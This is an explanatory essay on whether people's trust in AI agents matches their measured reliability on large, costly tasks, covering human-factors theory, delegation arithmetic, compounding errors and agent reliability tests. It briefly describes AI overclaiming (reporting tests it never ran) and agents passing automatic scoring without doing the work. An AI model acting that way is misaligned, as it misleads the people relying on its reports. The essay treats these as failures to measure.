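# Matching human trust to AI reliability in large, high-stakes tasks

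## Trust, reliance and reliability

Human-factors researchers study how people work with machines, including whether a person's trust in a machine matches how well it works. That question is older than AI, but it has become harder to answer now that people give AI systems whole projects as well as single questions. Suppose a manager at a small company pastes a paragraph into an AI system and asks for a grammar check. The manager reads the result in half a minute, can see whether it is right, and loses almost nothing if it isn't. A week later, the manager asks the same system to review the company's entire payments software before launch. The system makes hundreds of choices about where to look in forty thousand lines of code, then returns a one-page report with the verdict "ready". The manager can't read code, and if the verdict is wrong, the software may charge customers twice or send their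 money to strangers.

Trust here means a person's expectation that a system will do a given task well, when the person is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is using the system's output or letting it act, whatever the person says they feel about it. Delegation means handing over a task before seeing the result. The manager delegates the payments review, but someone who reads a suggested correction and decides whether to keep it is only judging advice. The manager delegates to an AI agent, which is an AI system that uses tools, such as a code editor or a program that runs tests, to carry out a task in many steps.

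Reliability is a property of the system. It measures how consistently the system performs a stated class of tasks under stated conditions, and how badly it fails. If two systems each review 95 in 100 modules correctly, but one leaves the rest visibly blank and the other marks them safe, the first is more reliable. Overclaiming is a particularly awkward failure, in which a system reports work that its own log shows it did not do, such as running 300 tests when the log lists 40.

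### When trust and reliance come apart

In *Trust in automation*, the engineers Lee and See (2004) treated trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Beliefs about a machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes action if circumstances allow, which they often don't. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

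People can also rely on AI they distrust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight computer science graduate students, who compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students had a low opinion of AI's accuracy but used it heavily. One called it "terrible at math" and still turned to it when stuck at two in the morning. Another used it "way more than I probably should" because nobody was there to judge. The students trusted teaching assistants' knowledge but avoided them for fear of looking incompetent. Eight interviews can't show how common this is, and they recorded stated preferences rather than study habits. Still, it is plausible that the students' trust in AI depended on how accurate they thought it was, while they used it because it was convenient and private.

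A larger survey found a similar pattern. Sonar, which sells code-checking software and so has an interest in people worrying about unchecked code, surveyed over 1,100 professional developers for its 2026 State of Code report. Some 96% did not fully trust AI-written code, yet only 48% always verified it before committing it to a project. Since the other 52% did not always verify it, at least 48% of all the developers must have both lacked full trust in AI code and sometimes let it through unchecked. This can be reasonable, since "not fully" covers everything from mild doubt to complete distrust, and skipping the check on a trivial change may be sensible. Trust and use can even move in opposite directions over time. In Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), a survey of more than 49,000 developers, use of AI tools went up while trust in them went down.

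To judge whether people were right to accept a system's output, a researcher needs to know how the system performed in each case, as well as how often people accepted it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that when a person accepts an output, the person and the system may simply have agreed, on either a correct answer or a wrong one.

### Calibrated trust

Lee and See plot a person's trust on the vertical axis of a graph against the machine's capability on the horizontal axis. Trust equals capability on the diagonal. The area above the diagonal is over-trust, where a person expects more of a system than its measured reliability supports. The area below is under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust.

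A person's trust can match a system's reliability on average and still be wrong on almost every job. This example uses invented numbers for ten jobs within the payments review. Reliability is the share of attempts the system gets right, and trust is the share the manager expects it to get right.

| Job | Reliability | Trust | Trust minus reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy names and formatting | 98% | 80% | −18 |
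| Find code that nothing uses | 97% | 80% | −17 |
| List functions that lack a test | 95% | 80% | −15 |
| Spot outdated, insecure components | 92% | 80% | −12 |
| Check currency arithmetic | 90% | 80% | −10 |
| Trace a refund through the accounts | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Find gaps in login permissions | 70% | 80% | +10 |
| Predict what happens if the bank's connection drops | 68% | 80% | +12 |
| Find double charges from simultaneous requests | 60% | 80% | +20 |
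| Judge compliance with card-industry rules | 50% | 80% | +30 |

Both columns average 80%, so comparing one overall trust rating with one overall test score would make the manager's trust look perfect, though it is right for only one job. On average the system fails at two of the ten jobs in each review, and the bottom four rows account for 1.52 of those two failures. A manager who knew which jobs were weak could check those four and catch about three quarters of the failures, assuming the checks work. This manager has no reason to check one job rather than another, and checking four at random would catch 40% of the failures on average.

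The manager's trust lacks resolution, Lee and See's term for how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. With poor resolution, a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow range of trust. In the table, capabilities from 50% to 98% all map onto 80% trust. Real measurements of trust are harder to compare with capability, because questionnaires typically ask for agreement on a scale such as 1 to 7, and nobody can say what success rate a 5 stands for.

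Lee and See add specificity, which can be functional or temporal. Functional specificity is high when a person holds separate expectations for separate parts or modes of a system, and low when one opinion covers the whole. The manager's flat 80% probably comes from low functional specificity, with one opinion of the assistant formed over grammar checks and then applied to ten different jobs. Temporal specificity is high when trust changes as soon as the system does, for example when the developer replaces the underlying model, and low when trust follows only the long-run record. Calibrated trust in the full sense has all of these properties, so it matches measured reliability on the same class of task and changes when that reliability changes.

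In Lee and See's account, people base such expectations on three kinds of information: performance (what the machine has done so far), process (how it works, and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. The manager can't follow the process and so has to rely on performance, which the manager sees mostly in corrected paragraphs.

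These questions matter mainly because the manager cannot watch the work. Lee and See argue that trust takes the place of supervision when direct observation becomes impractical, and that it guides reliance when a machine is too complex to understand completely. Both conditions hold in a forty-thousand-line review.

### Misuse and disuse

Over-trust and under-trust are states of mind. The usual terms for the behaviour that can follow from them, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or under-using automation. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours while its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper-mill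 operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Disuse can begin for good reasons. Parasuraman and Riley trace much of it to false alarms, which are more common when designers ignore how rare the target is. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 99% of faulty lines of code and wrongly flags only 1% of sound ones. In 100,000 lines with 100 faults, it raises 99 correct flags and 999 false ones, so about 9% of its flags are real. A developer who gets frustrated and stops reading the flags will miss the 99 faults it correctly identified.

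Frightening people about AI is therefore a doubtful way to correct over-trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), on warnings in health information, cautions that lowering trust may lead people to avoid a system altogether without improving their decisions about when to use it. In the table, if a manager's trust fell from 80% to 60% on every job, it would match the AI's reliability on double charges but be further from it on the six most reliable jobs.

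Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output over contrary evidence (an error of commission) or to miss what the system fails to flag (an error of omission). The manager makes an error of commission if the AI reviewer passes a refund function and the manager launches despite a customer's complaint about it. It is an error of omission if nobody thinks about refunds because the reviewer never mentions them. Complacency, a related problem, is watching an automated system too little because it seems to be working well. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency sets in when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Most people who delegate work to an AI agent are in that position, since they usually delegate it so they can do something else.

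Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice when one would accept the same or worse advice from a person. The term doesn't cover people who ignore an algorithm because it is bad, or who ignore all advisers, human or not. One common explanation is that people forgive a machine's errors less readily than a colleague's. Another is that a person who makes a mistake by following an algorithm has nobody to share the blame with. Aversion and automation bias are not fixed personality traits, and Pal and colleagues note that the same user may show both in different settings.

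### The work that automation leaves to people

Parasuraman and Riley use a further category, abuse, for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving people with whatever work remains. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) had already described this leftover work in chemical plants and cockpits. Designers tend to see the operator as unreliable, so they automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, mainly watching the machine for faults.

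People are bad at monitoring a source where very little happens. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not do this effectively for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks.

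Bainbridge saw a more serious difficulty in asking operators to monitor an automatic system that a company installed because it does the job better than they do. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable in general. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge wrote. Without practice, operators also lose the skills they need to step in, and they usually have to step in when something unusual is wrong and the work takes more skill than average. So the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

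Some of these problems apply to AI agents more than others. A control room runs in real time, but a manager reading a finished code review can pause, reread it or hire a second reviewer. The half-hour limit on vigilance therefore applies mainly to people who watch agents as they work. The problem of competence applies in full, since someone who needed the system because they couldn't do the review can't easily tell a good review from a bad one. They face a checking cost, which is the time, money and skill needed to find out whether delegated work is right. This cost can cancel out the benefit of delegating. Bainbridge mentions a study in which operators performed worse with a computer aid, because they went on making the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

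### Scope and stakes

The payments review differs from the grammar check in two ways that are easy to run together. Scope is how much work one delegation covers, counted in steps, human working time or decisions left to the system. Stakes are the size and reversibility of the loss if the work is wrong. Each can be high without the other:

- Small and cheap: correcting the commas in one paragraph of an internal memo.
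- Small and costly: paying one large invoice to an account number the system has read off a scan. It takes seconds, and the money may not come back.
- Large and cheap: captioning 20,000 holiday photographs while the originals stay untouched. It is days of human work, and a bad result costs a second attempt.
- Large and costly: reviewing the whole payments system before launch.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind make the same distinction in more detail. Their framework lists eleven characteristics of a delegated task. Complexity and duration correspond roughly to scope, and criticality and reversibility to stakes. They count drafting an email as reversible and sending it as irreversible. They are right to list verifiability separately, because the effort of checking a task doesn't depend only on its scope. A computer can check a long formal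 proof automatically, while a short piece of open-ended research may take an expert an afternoon to check.

The distinction matters for reading evidence because a study can vary one without varying the other. Researchers who measure AI systems often report a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. A time horizon of two hours at 50% means that the system completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. This measures scope, so even a very long time horizon doesn't settle whether to let the system pay the invoice, which takes a person two minutes.

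### What each kind of evidence can establish

To show that trust matches reliability, researchers have to measure both on the same class of task, and most kinds of evidence supply only one of them. Researchers can use theory to calculate how much trust a task would justify if a system had a given reliability, but they still have to measure the system's actual reliability. Tests of AI systems measure reliability for the tasks and conditions tested, but they don't measure what users expect.

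Experiments on people can establish causes, because the researcher changes one thing, such as the size of a possible loss, and keeps the rest the same. However, the tasks are often short and the losses small or imaginary. Usage records capture large amounts of real work, but researchers do not control what else varies. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI systems, shows the limits of such records, which contain what users say next but reveal little about their private beliefs and later decisions. Researchers can ask about beliefs directly in surveys, but they then rely on people's own accounts of their behaviour rather than observing it.

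A case such as the grounding of the Royal Majesty shows that a failure can happen, and often how, but not how often, because uneventful voyages aren't written up. Trials of remedies test whether a warning, a training course or a redesign changes what people do. Lower reliance alone doesn't show better calibration, because people may have stopped using correct output as well as incorrect output.

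## How much trust a large or costly task can justify

Whether a system is reliable enough for a task depends on what success is worth and what failure costs. Let p be the probability that the system gets the task right, G the gain if it does and L the loss if it doesn't, both compared with leaving the task undone. On average, delegating is worth pG − (1 − p)L. That is above zero when

p > L / (L + G)

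If a failure does nine times as much harm as a success does good, the system has to succeed more than 90% of the time to be worth using. If it does 999 times as much harm, the system has to succeed more than 99.9% of the time. For a grammar check, where the harm and benefit are about equal, anything above 50% is enough. A large, high-stakes task therefore needs a more reliable system, even though reliability usually falls as tasks grow.

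Trust has to match reliability most closely when reliability is near the break-even point. Suppose a successful payments review is worth $5,000 to the manager from the previous section, and a wrong "ready" verdict costs $100,000. The break-even point is 100/105, or 95.2%. If the system is right 95% of the time, delegating loses $250 on average (0.95 × $5,000 − 0.05 × $100,000). A manager who believed the figure was 98% would expect to gain $2,900 and would delegate. The same three-point mistake about the grammar check would not change the decision, because 95% and 98% are both far above its break-even point of 50%.

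The formula compares using the AI system with leaving the task undone. If a competent person could do the review instead, the system has to beat that person's result, which is a higher bar. The formula also treats a 1% chance of losing 100 as equal to a certain loss of 1. A company that could not survive losing 100 should set L higher than the amount it would lose.

### Paying for a check

The manager could also have someone check the review before acting on it. Let c be the cost of the check and d its catch rate, the share of failures it finds. Assume that a caught failure costs nothing further, since the manager just throws the review away. Delegating with a check is then worth pG − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c, and checking beats not checking when

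(1 − p)dL > c

The left side is the average loss that the check prevents. A developer who knows payments software might check the review at a cost of 2 and catch 60% of failures. The manager, who can't read code, might spend time worth 10 on it and catch 20%. The system is right 95% of the time in every row below.

| | Gain from successes | Loss from missed failures | Cost of checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
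| No check | 4.75 | −5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Developer checks (c = 2, d = 0.6) | 4.75 | −2 | −2 | +0.75 |
| Manager checks (c = 10, d = 0.2) | 4.75 | −4 | −10 | −9.25 |

If the developer is available, the manager should delegate and have the review checked. Otherwise, the manager shouldn't delegate at all, even though p is the same. Two people can therefore have the same, perfectly calibrated trust in a system and be right to make opposite decisions about delegating to it.

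The developer's check creates two thresholds. Below 93.3% reliability, delegating loses money even with the check. Between 93.3% and 96.7%, it pays to delegate and check, and above 96.7% the check costs more than it saves. Doctors also face two thresholds when they decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives one probability of disease at which testing becomes worthwhile and a higher one at which the doctor should treat without testing. The manager's own check is so poor that it isn't worth paying for at any value of p.

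Larger tasks tend to move people from the developer's row towards the manager's. Checking one corrected paragraph takes seconds, but checking a verdict on forty thousand lines of code can mean redoing much of the review.

The discussion so far assumes that the person who decides whether to check also bears the loss, but in a company these are often different people. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much to delegate and how hard to check, while the institution bears its own, different loss from mistakes. The worker redoes the task after catching an error, and each extra unit of checking effort finds fewer errors than the last. The value of delegating changes linearly with the share of work delegated, so the worker's best choice is almost always to delegate everything or nothing. A tiny change in the worker's checking skill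 or the system's quality can switch the worker from one way of working to another.

Under the simpler formulas above, a more reliable system can leave a company worse off. Suppose an employee has access to the developer's check and gains 5 from a success, but bears only 20 of the company's 100 loss from a failure. Checking is worthwhile for the employee when 12(1 − p) > 2, or when p is below 83.3%. If the system is right 83% of the time, the employee checks, and the company loses an average of 6.8 from missed failures. If it is right 84% of the time, the employee stops checking, and the average loss from failures rises to 16. (The company would rather the employee didn't delegate in either case.) Huang and colleagues find the same pattern for institutions without assuming automation bias or any mistaken belief about the system. An employer who sees unchecked AI work therefore can't conclude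 that the staff trust AI too much.

### How errors build up over many steps

People rarely know p for a whole project directly, so they often estimate it from how well a system does on small pieces. If a system gets each step right with probability 0.99 and the task has 100 steps, the chance of getting them all right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To reach the 95.2% that the payments review needs, the system would have to get each step right with probability of about 0.9995.

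*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the same formula to calculate how long a task can be. A system with step accuracy a can complete ln(s)/ln(a) steps with success rate s. At 99% accuracy per step, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9%, 693 steps. An improvement that looks trivial on a test of single questions can therefore let a system handle tasks ten times as long.

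Both calculations require every step to be equally hard, errors to be independent, and a single error to ruin the task. Real work can violate all of these conditions, which can make the results too high or too low.

An agent that fixes its own errors is much more likely to finish a long task. With a 1% chance of error at each step, an agent has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps correctly. If it runs tests as it works and fixes nine in ten of its errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.1% per step and the chance of success rises to about 90%.

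Correlation between errors can matter even more. If a system misreads the instructions in 1% of runs and gets every step wrong, but gets everything right in the other 99%, then each step is right 99% of the time and 99% of runs succeed. If 100 runs each contain exactly one error, at a different step each time, then each step is still right 99% of the time, but no run succeeds. So with a step accuracy of 99%, the success rate on the whole task can be anywhere from 0% to 99%. It is 37% if errors are independent.

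Step accuracy can also fall as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving language models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and asking them to keep a running total as new words came in, a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The more mistakes the researchers planted in the record of a model's earlier answers, the worse the model did at turn 100. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not show this effect. Most current agents reason this way, which removes one cause of compounding errors for them.

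Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave a small reasoning model 100 chains of simple arithmetic, in which each answer feeds into the next, and ran each chain eight times at each of two lengths. The model got every step right in 697 of 800 runs of the 24-step task. When the same 24 steps formed the first half of a 48-step task, it got them all right in 573 of 800. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in which the model had to look up values. A second model from another developer also did worse on the shared steps in longer tasks. Both models are small and arithmetic chains aren't projects, so the size of the drop may not carry over to the strongest agents. But the experiment shows that a researcher can't safely estimate an agent's reliability on a large task by testing the pieces alone and multiplying their success rates.

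Engineers can sometimes keep errors from compounding by having a language model answer each step repeatedly and putting the answers to a vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes a system that used this method to complete a 20-disk puzzle of over a million moves without a mistake.

The 2025 paper reports that voting worked because repeated attempts at a move rarely settled on the same wrong answer. The method suits a puzzle because every move has one right answer to vote on, unlike most choices in a payments review. *LEAD* (2026), on long chains of reasoning, finds that breaking up a long task is necessary for stability, but that running every step in complete isolation makes local errors irreversible because later steps lack the memory needed to detect them.

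### From a 50% horizon to a 99% one

Researchers often summarise an agent by its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The next section gives measured values. A 50% success rate is too low for the payments review, so the manager needs to know how much shorter the task has to be for 95% or 99% success.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a skilled person would need, not how long the agent runs. The agent's success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The horizon at any other success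 rate p is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln(p)/ln(0.5). With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, that gives about 5 hours at 80% and 14 minutes at 99%.

Ord drew on tests by METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. For the best model at the time, METR put the 50% horizon at 59 minutes and the 80% horizon at 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. The constant-hazard model gives 0.32, which is close given how noisy the data were. The model is also intuitive, since a long task may be a string of subtasks that an agent must complete without failing any. Ord limited the claim to METR's set of tasks, and noted that people's success rates on them fell more slowly than the model predicts, perhaps because people are better at recovering from mistakes.

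In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis that the risk of failure stays constant during a task. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* cites a reanalysis that fitted a Weibull curve, whose "shape" parameter lets the risk rise or fall. A shape of 1 means constant risk, and a shape below 1 means falling risk. Every AI model had a shape below 1, at around 0.6. For a given 50% horizon, falling risk means better results on very long tasks and worse results on short ones, because more of the failures come early. METR fits a third curve, the log-logistic, which matches the data about as well as the Weibull.

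The table shows the values from each curve for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The Weibull curve has a shape of 0.6, and the log-logistic curve has a slope of 1, which makes its 80% horizon a quarter of its 50% horizon.

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes | 4 hours |
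| 95.2% (payments review, unchecked) | 1 hour 8 minutes | 12 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds | 10 minutes |

All three curves are constructed to agree at 50%, but at 99% the longest horizon is about seventeen times the shortest. Ord reports a wider gap between the two fitted curves, with the Weibull 99% horizon a twentieth of the log-logistic one, and calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

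These curves also may not describe what happens inside a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. Across all tasks, 70% of one-hour jobs succeed, 53% of two-hour jobs and 43% of three-hour jobs. The chance of getting through the next hour seems to improve, from 70% to 76% to 81%, but no single task becomes safer. The average rises because hard tasks fail sooner, leaving a larger share of easy ones. Ord noted this possibility in 2025, and Zhao proves that it applies to METR's type of curve in general. Even a precisely measured curve of this type can't rule out a risk that rises within each task.

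Running the same task several times provides more information, because it shows whether failures are concentrated in particular tasks. Zhao's reanalysis of METR's repeated runs found no evidence that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, and for some of the leading models it suggested that the risk rises. But this result holds only if the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps on their own, which was not true in Zhao's arithmetic experiment. The constant-hazard model is still a quick way to see that an AI with a 16-hour horizon at 50% reliability has a much shorter horizon at 99%, but it isn't a good basis for deciding that a particular 14-minute job is safe to delegate unchecked.

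### How much testing a reliability claim needs

Instead of extrapolating, one can test the system at the reliability the task requires. If a system fails with probability q, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − q) to the power n. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the highest failure rate at which a clean record would still have at least a 5% chance. This limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication and might think the risk was zero.

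Showing 90% reliability this way takes 29 trials without a failure. Showing 99.9% takes about 3,000, or more than 4,700 if one trial fails. Smaller tests can create trust that a system doesn't deserve. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts. A well-known test with 313 prompts would find no harmful answers 73% of the time, and even the largest test in that review, with 2,100 prompts, was too small to bring that chance below 5%.

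Safety engineers faced the same arithmetic problem decades ago, with much stricter targets. Some aircraft systems must fail less than once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. Fixing bugs along the way doesn't make testing practical, because the bugs that cause frequent failures turn up first and each remaining one takes longer to find.

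Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Someone who starts with no idea of a system's failure rate, and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should expect a 50:50 chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing. To expect the same chance of a billion failure-free hours, that person would first have to see the system run for a billion hours without failing.

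Most delegated work doesn't need one-in-a-billion reliability, and 3,000 trials may be practical for a small task. A company could spend an afternoon testing whether an AI system reads account numbers correctly on 3,000 old invoices. Even a high-stakes task can be practical to test if each trial is quick enough. Butler and Finelli allow for a system that handles one input a month but that engineers can test ten times a second. It would need only 16 days of testing to meet their aircraft target.

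Large scope makes testing much harder. Suppose each task would take a skilled person a month. An agent may finish one in far less time, and a company can run many copies at once, so running time may not be the main obstacle. But somebody has to find 3,000 different tasks that resemble the real work, because 3,000 runs of one task mostly show how the system does on that task. If a person has to do each task to provide a standard for comparison, that is 250 years of work. If an expert can instead judge each result in two days, it is still about 25 years of work. Looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made a related point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Faster computers had made it feasible to run far more tests, so doubts had shifted to whether the method for judging the results was trustworthy.

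The system may also change before testing is finished, because a developer may replace the underlying model. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper discusses the same difficulty with bug fixes. A fix can introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the changed program for a long time without failure.

### Evidence beyond clean trials

The usual reply is that nobody starts from complete ignorance, since an earlier version of the system may have a long record, or similar systems may have done well on similar work. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including such knowledge explicitly in the calculation. It also warns that using a cautious 95% limit to make decisions can lead to worse ones. The right input to the delegation formula is the average failure rate that the evidence supports, which is lower than the 95% limit. If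 every success rate seems equally likely beforehand, 998 trials without a failure bring the expected success rate to 99.9%. That is about a third of the number of trials the rule of three requires.

But evidence from earlier tasks justifies trust in a new one only to the extent that the tasks are similar. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that engineers had no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software were. They also calculated that if a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable product in all n attempts, someone starting from ignorance should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore justify only 92% confidence. Someone can start with a stronger belief, but then most of the final confidence comes from that belief and hardly any from the track record. For the payments review, a vendor's good record on small code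 reviews is relevant, but those reviews are a different class of task.

Another reply is to test the parts separately. A company could run many short trials of how the agent handles refunds, logins and currency. It would then have to combine the results into an estimate for the whole task, and that calculation often assumes that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli show how much this assumption matters. If three versions of a program each fail once in a million runs, and the system uses the majority answer, independent errors would bring the failure rate down to about three in a trillion. If the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, the true rate could be hundreds of thousands of times higher. They cite an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of one program ran on a million test inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.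 Littlewood and Strigini explain that this should be expected even when the programmers never talk to each other, because some inputs are harder for everyone to handle correctly.

AI systems that check other AI systems have the same weakness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), two AI overseers both accepted 13.3% of false claims, and their errors had a correlation of about 0.25. If two checkers each miss 20% of failures, 4% of failures will get past both when their errors are independent, and 8% will when the correlation is 0.25. The second checker still helps in that case, but a manager who multiplies the two miss rates will underestimate the remaining risk by half.

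Checking parts works better when the check happens inside the full task. Zhao recommends recording whether an agent is still on track at fixed points during a long run, which would reveal the extra errors that tests of isolated pieces miss. Zhao also gave the model the second half of the 48-step chain as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate answer, and its error rate fell back to the level of a short task. In practice, someone has to verify that intermediate answer. For the payments review, this would mean splitting the work into several tasks and checking each result before delegating the next.

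Engineers can also add protection around a system so that it doesn't need to be as reliable. Littlewood and Strigini describe guidelines for British nuclear plants under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. The rest of the plant's safety had to come from separate protection. The manager could do something similar by launching the payments software to a few customers first, with a hard cap on how much money it can move. If that reduces the loss from a wrong verdict from 100 to 20, the break-even point falls from 95.2% to 80%, and the same 95% reliable system is worth +3.75 without any check. The safety argument then depends on the cap, which may be a few lines of ordinary code. Arguing that a few lines contain no dangerous fault is much easier than arguing that an AI agent will review forty thousand lines correctly.

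The strongest substitute for testing is to have a computer verify the output, where possible. Tomašev and colleagues say that tasks such as mathematical proof and formal code verification allow "trustless" delegation, because the person doesn't have to rely on the system's record. In the formula, the check for such a task has a very low cost and a catch rate close to 1. If the payments review had a check that cost 0.1 and caught 99.9% of failures, even a system that was right only half the time would be worth +2.35 per attempt.

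Partial verification also reduces the testing needed, because testers only have to sample the inputs that the proof doesn't cover. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that sampling alone would need about three billion clean runs to show a failure rate below one in a billion. If a proof covers all but a millionth of the inputs the program will receive, about 3,000 clean runs on the rest would be enough.

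However, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, a proof applies only to a formal description of a product and its environment, and that description may not match the world. For example, a computer could verify that the payments software never charges the same order number twice. But if the website creates two order numbers when a customer presses "pay" twice, the customer is charged twice even though the proof holds.

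## Tests of how reliably AI systems work and report

The payments review from the earlier sections needs a system that is right more than 95.2% of the time. The manager can't learn from most published tests whether an agent is that good. A typical test runs an agent once on each of a fixed set of tasks and reports the share it completed. An agent that scores 80% might fail the same fifth of the tasks on every run, or a different fifth each time. The score also doesn't measure how serious the failures are, and they could be anything from a blank page to a deleted database.

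### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to split reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it copes when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user words the request differently. Predictability is whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail. Safety, in their narrow sense, is how often it breaks a rule, such as a requirement to check a customer's identity, and how bad the consequences are.

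They measure these with twelve metrics. For outcome consistency, they run each task several times, let p be the share of runs that succeed, and average this over all tasks:

(2p − 1)²

Suppose two agents each attempt ten jobs five times and succeed in 80% of the runs. The first completes the same eight jobs every time and never completes the other two, so it scores 1 for consistency. The second completes every job four times out of five and scores 0.36. A manager can find the first agent's two weak jobs and give them to someone else, but can't safely leave the second agent unsupervised on any job.

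To measure predictability, they ask the agent for its confidence c after each task, set y to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and compute 1 minus the average of (c − y)². An agent that succeeds at 80% of its tasks and states 80% confidence in every one scores 0.84. Like the manager whose trust was 80% for all ten jobs, it has perfect calibration but no discrimination, meaning its confidence doesn't separate successes from failures. An agent that stated 100% confidence in its successes and 0% in its failures would score 1.

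The safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity of violations, where a serious violation counts as 1 and a minor one as 0.25. Rabanser and colleagues leave this score out of their overall average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster 1% of the time would still get a high average.

The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, and made tools fail 20% of the time.

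Accuracy rose a lot over those two years, but overall reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Recent models broke fewer rules and were better calibrated, and most models handled tool failures well. But they still gave different results on repeated runs, and many did worse when a request was reworded. On GAIA, they got no better at telling their successes from their failures. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is a concern for anyone with payments software.

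Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability may come from the consistency formula. An agent that fails a job five times out of five scores a perfect 1 for consistency, while a better version that succeeds three times out of five scores only 0.04. Consistency scores can therefore stall while agents become more useful. This problem doesn't affect the results on reworded requests or discrimination. The study also doesn't cover today's strongest agents, which are newer than its most recent models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

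A faulty test can make a system look less trustworthy than it is. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves a task and says so confidently looks overconfident. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 for their main results. When they compared the two sets, almost every agent's predictability was better on the sound tasks.

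### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizons, which the previous section used, start with people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. METR then runs an agent six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all, and has people review suspicious runs in case the agent got past the automatic scoring without doing the work. Finally, it fits the log-logistic curve from the previous section to the results:

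chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

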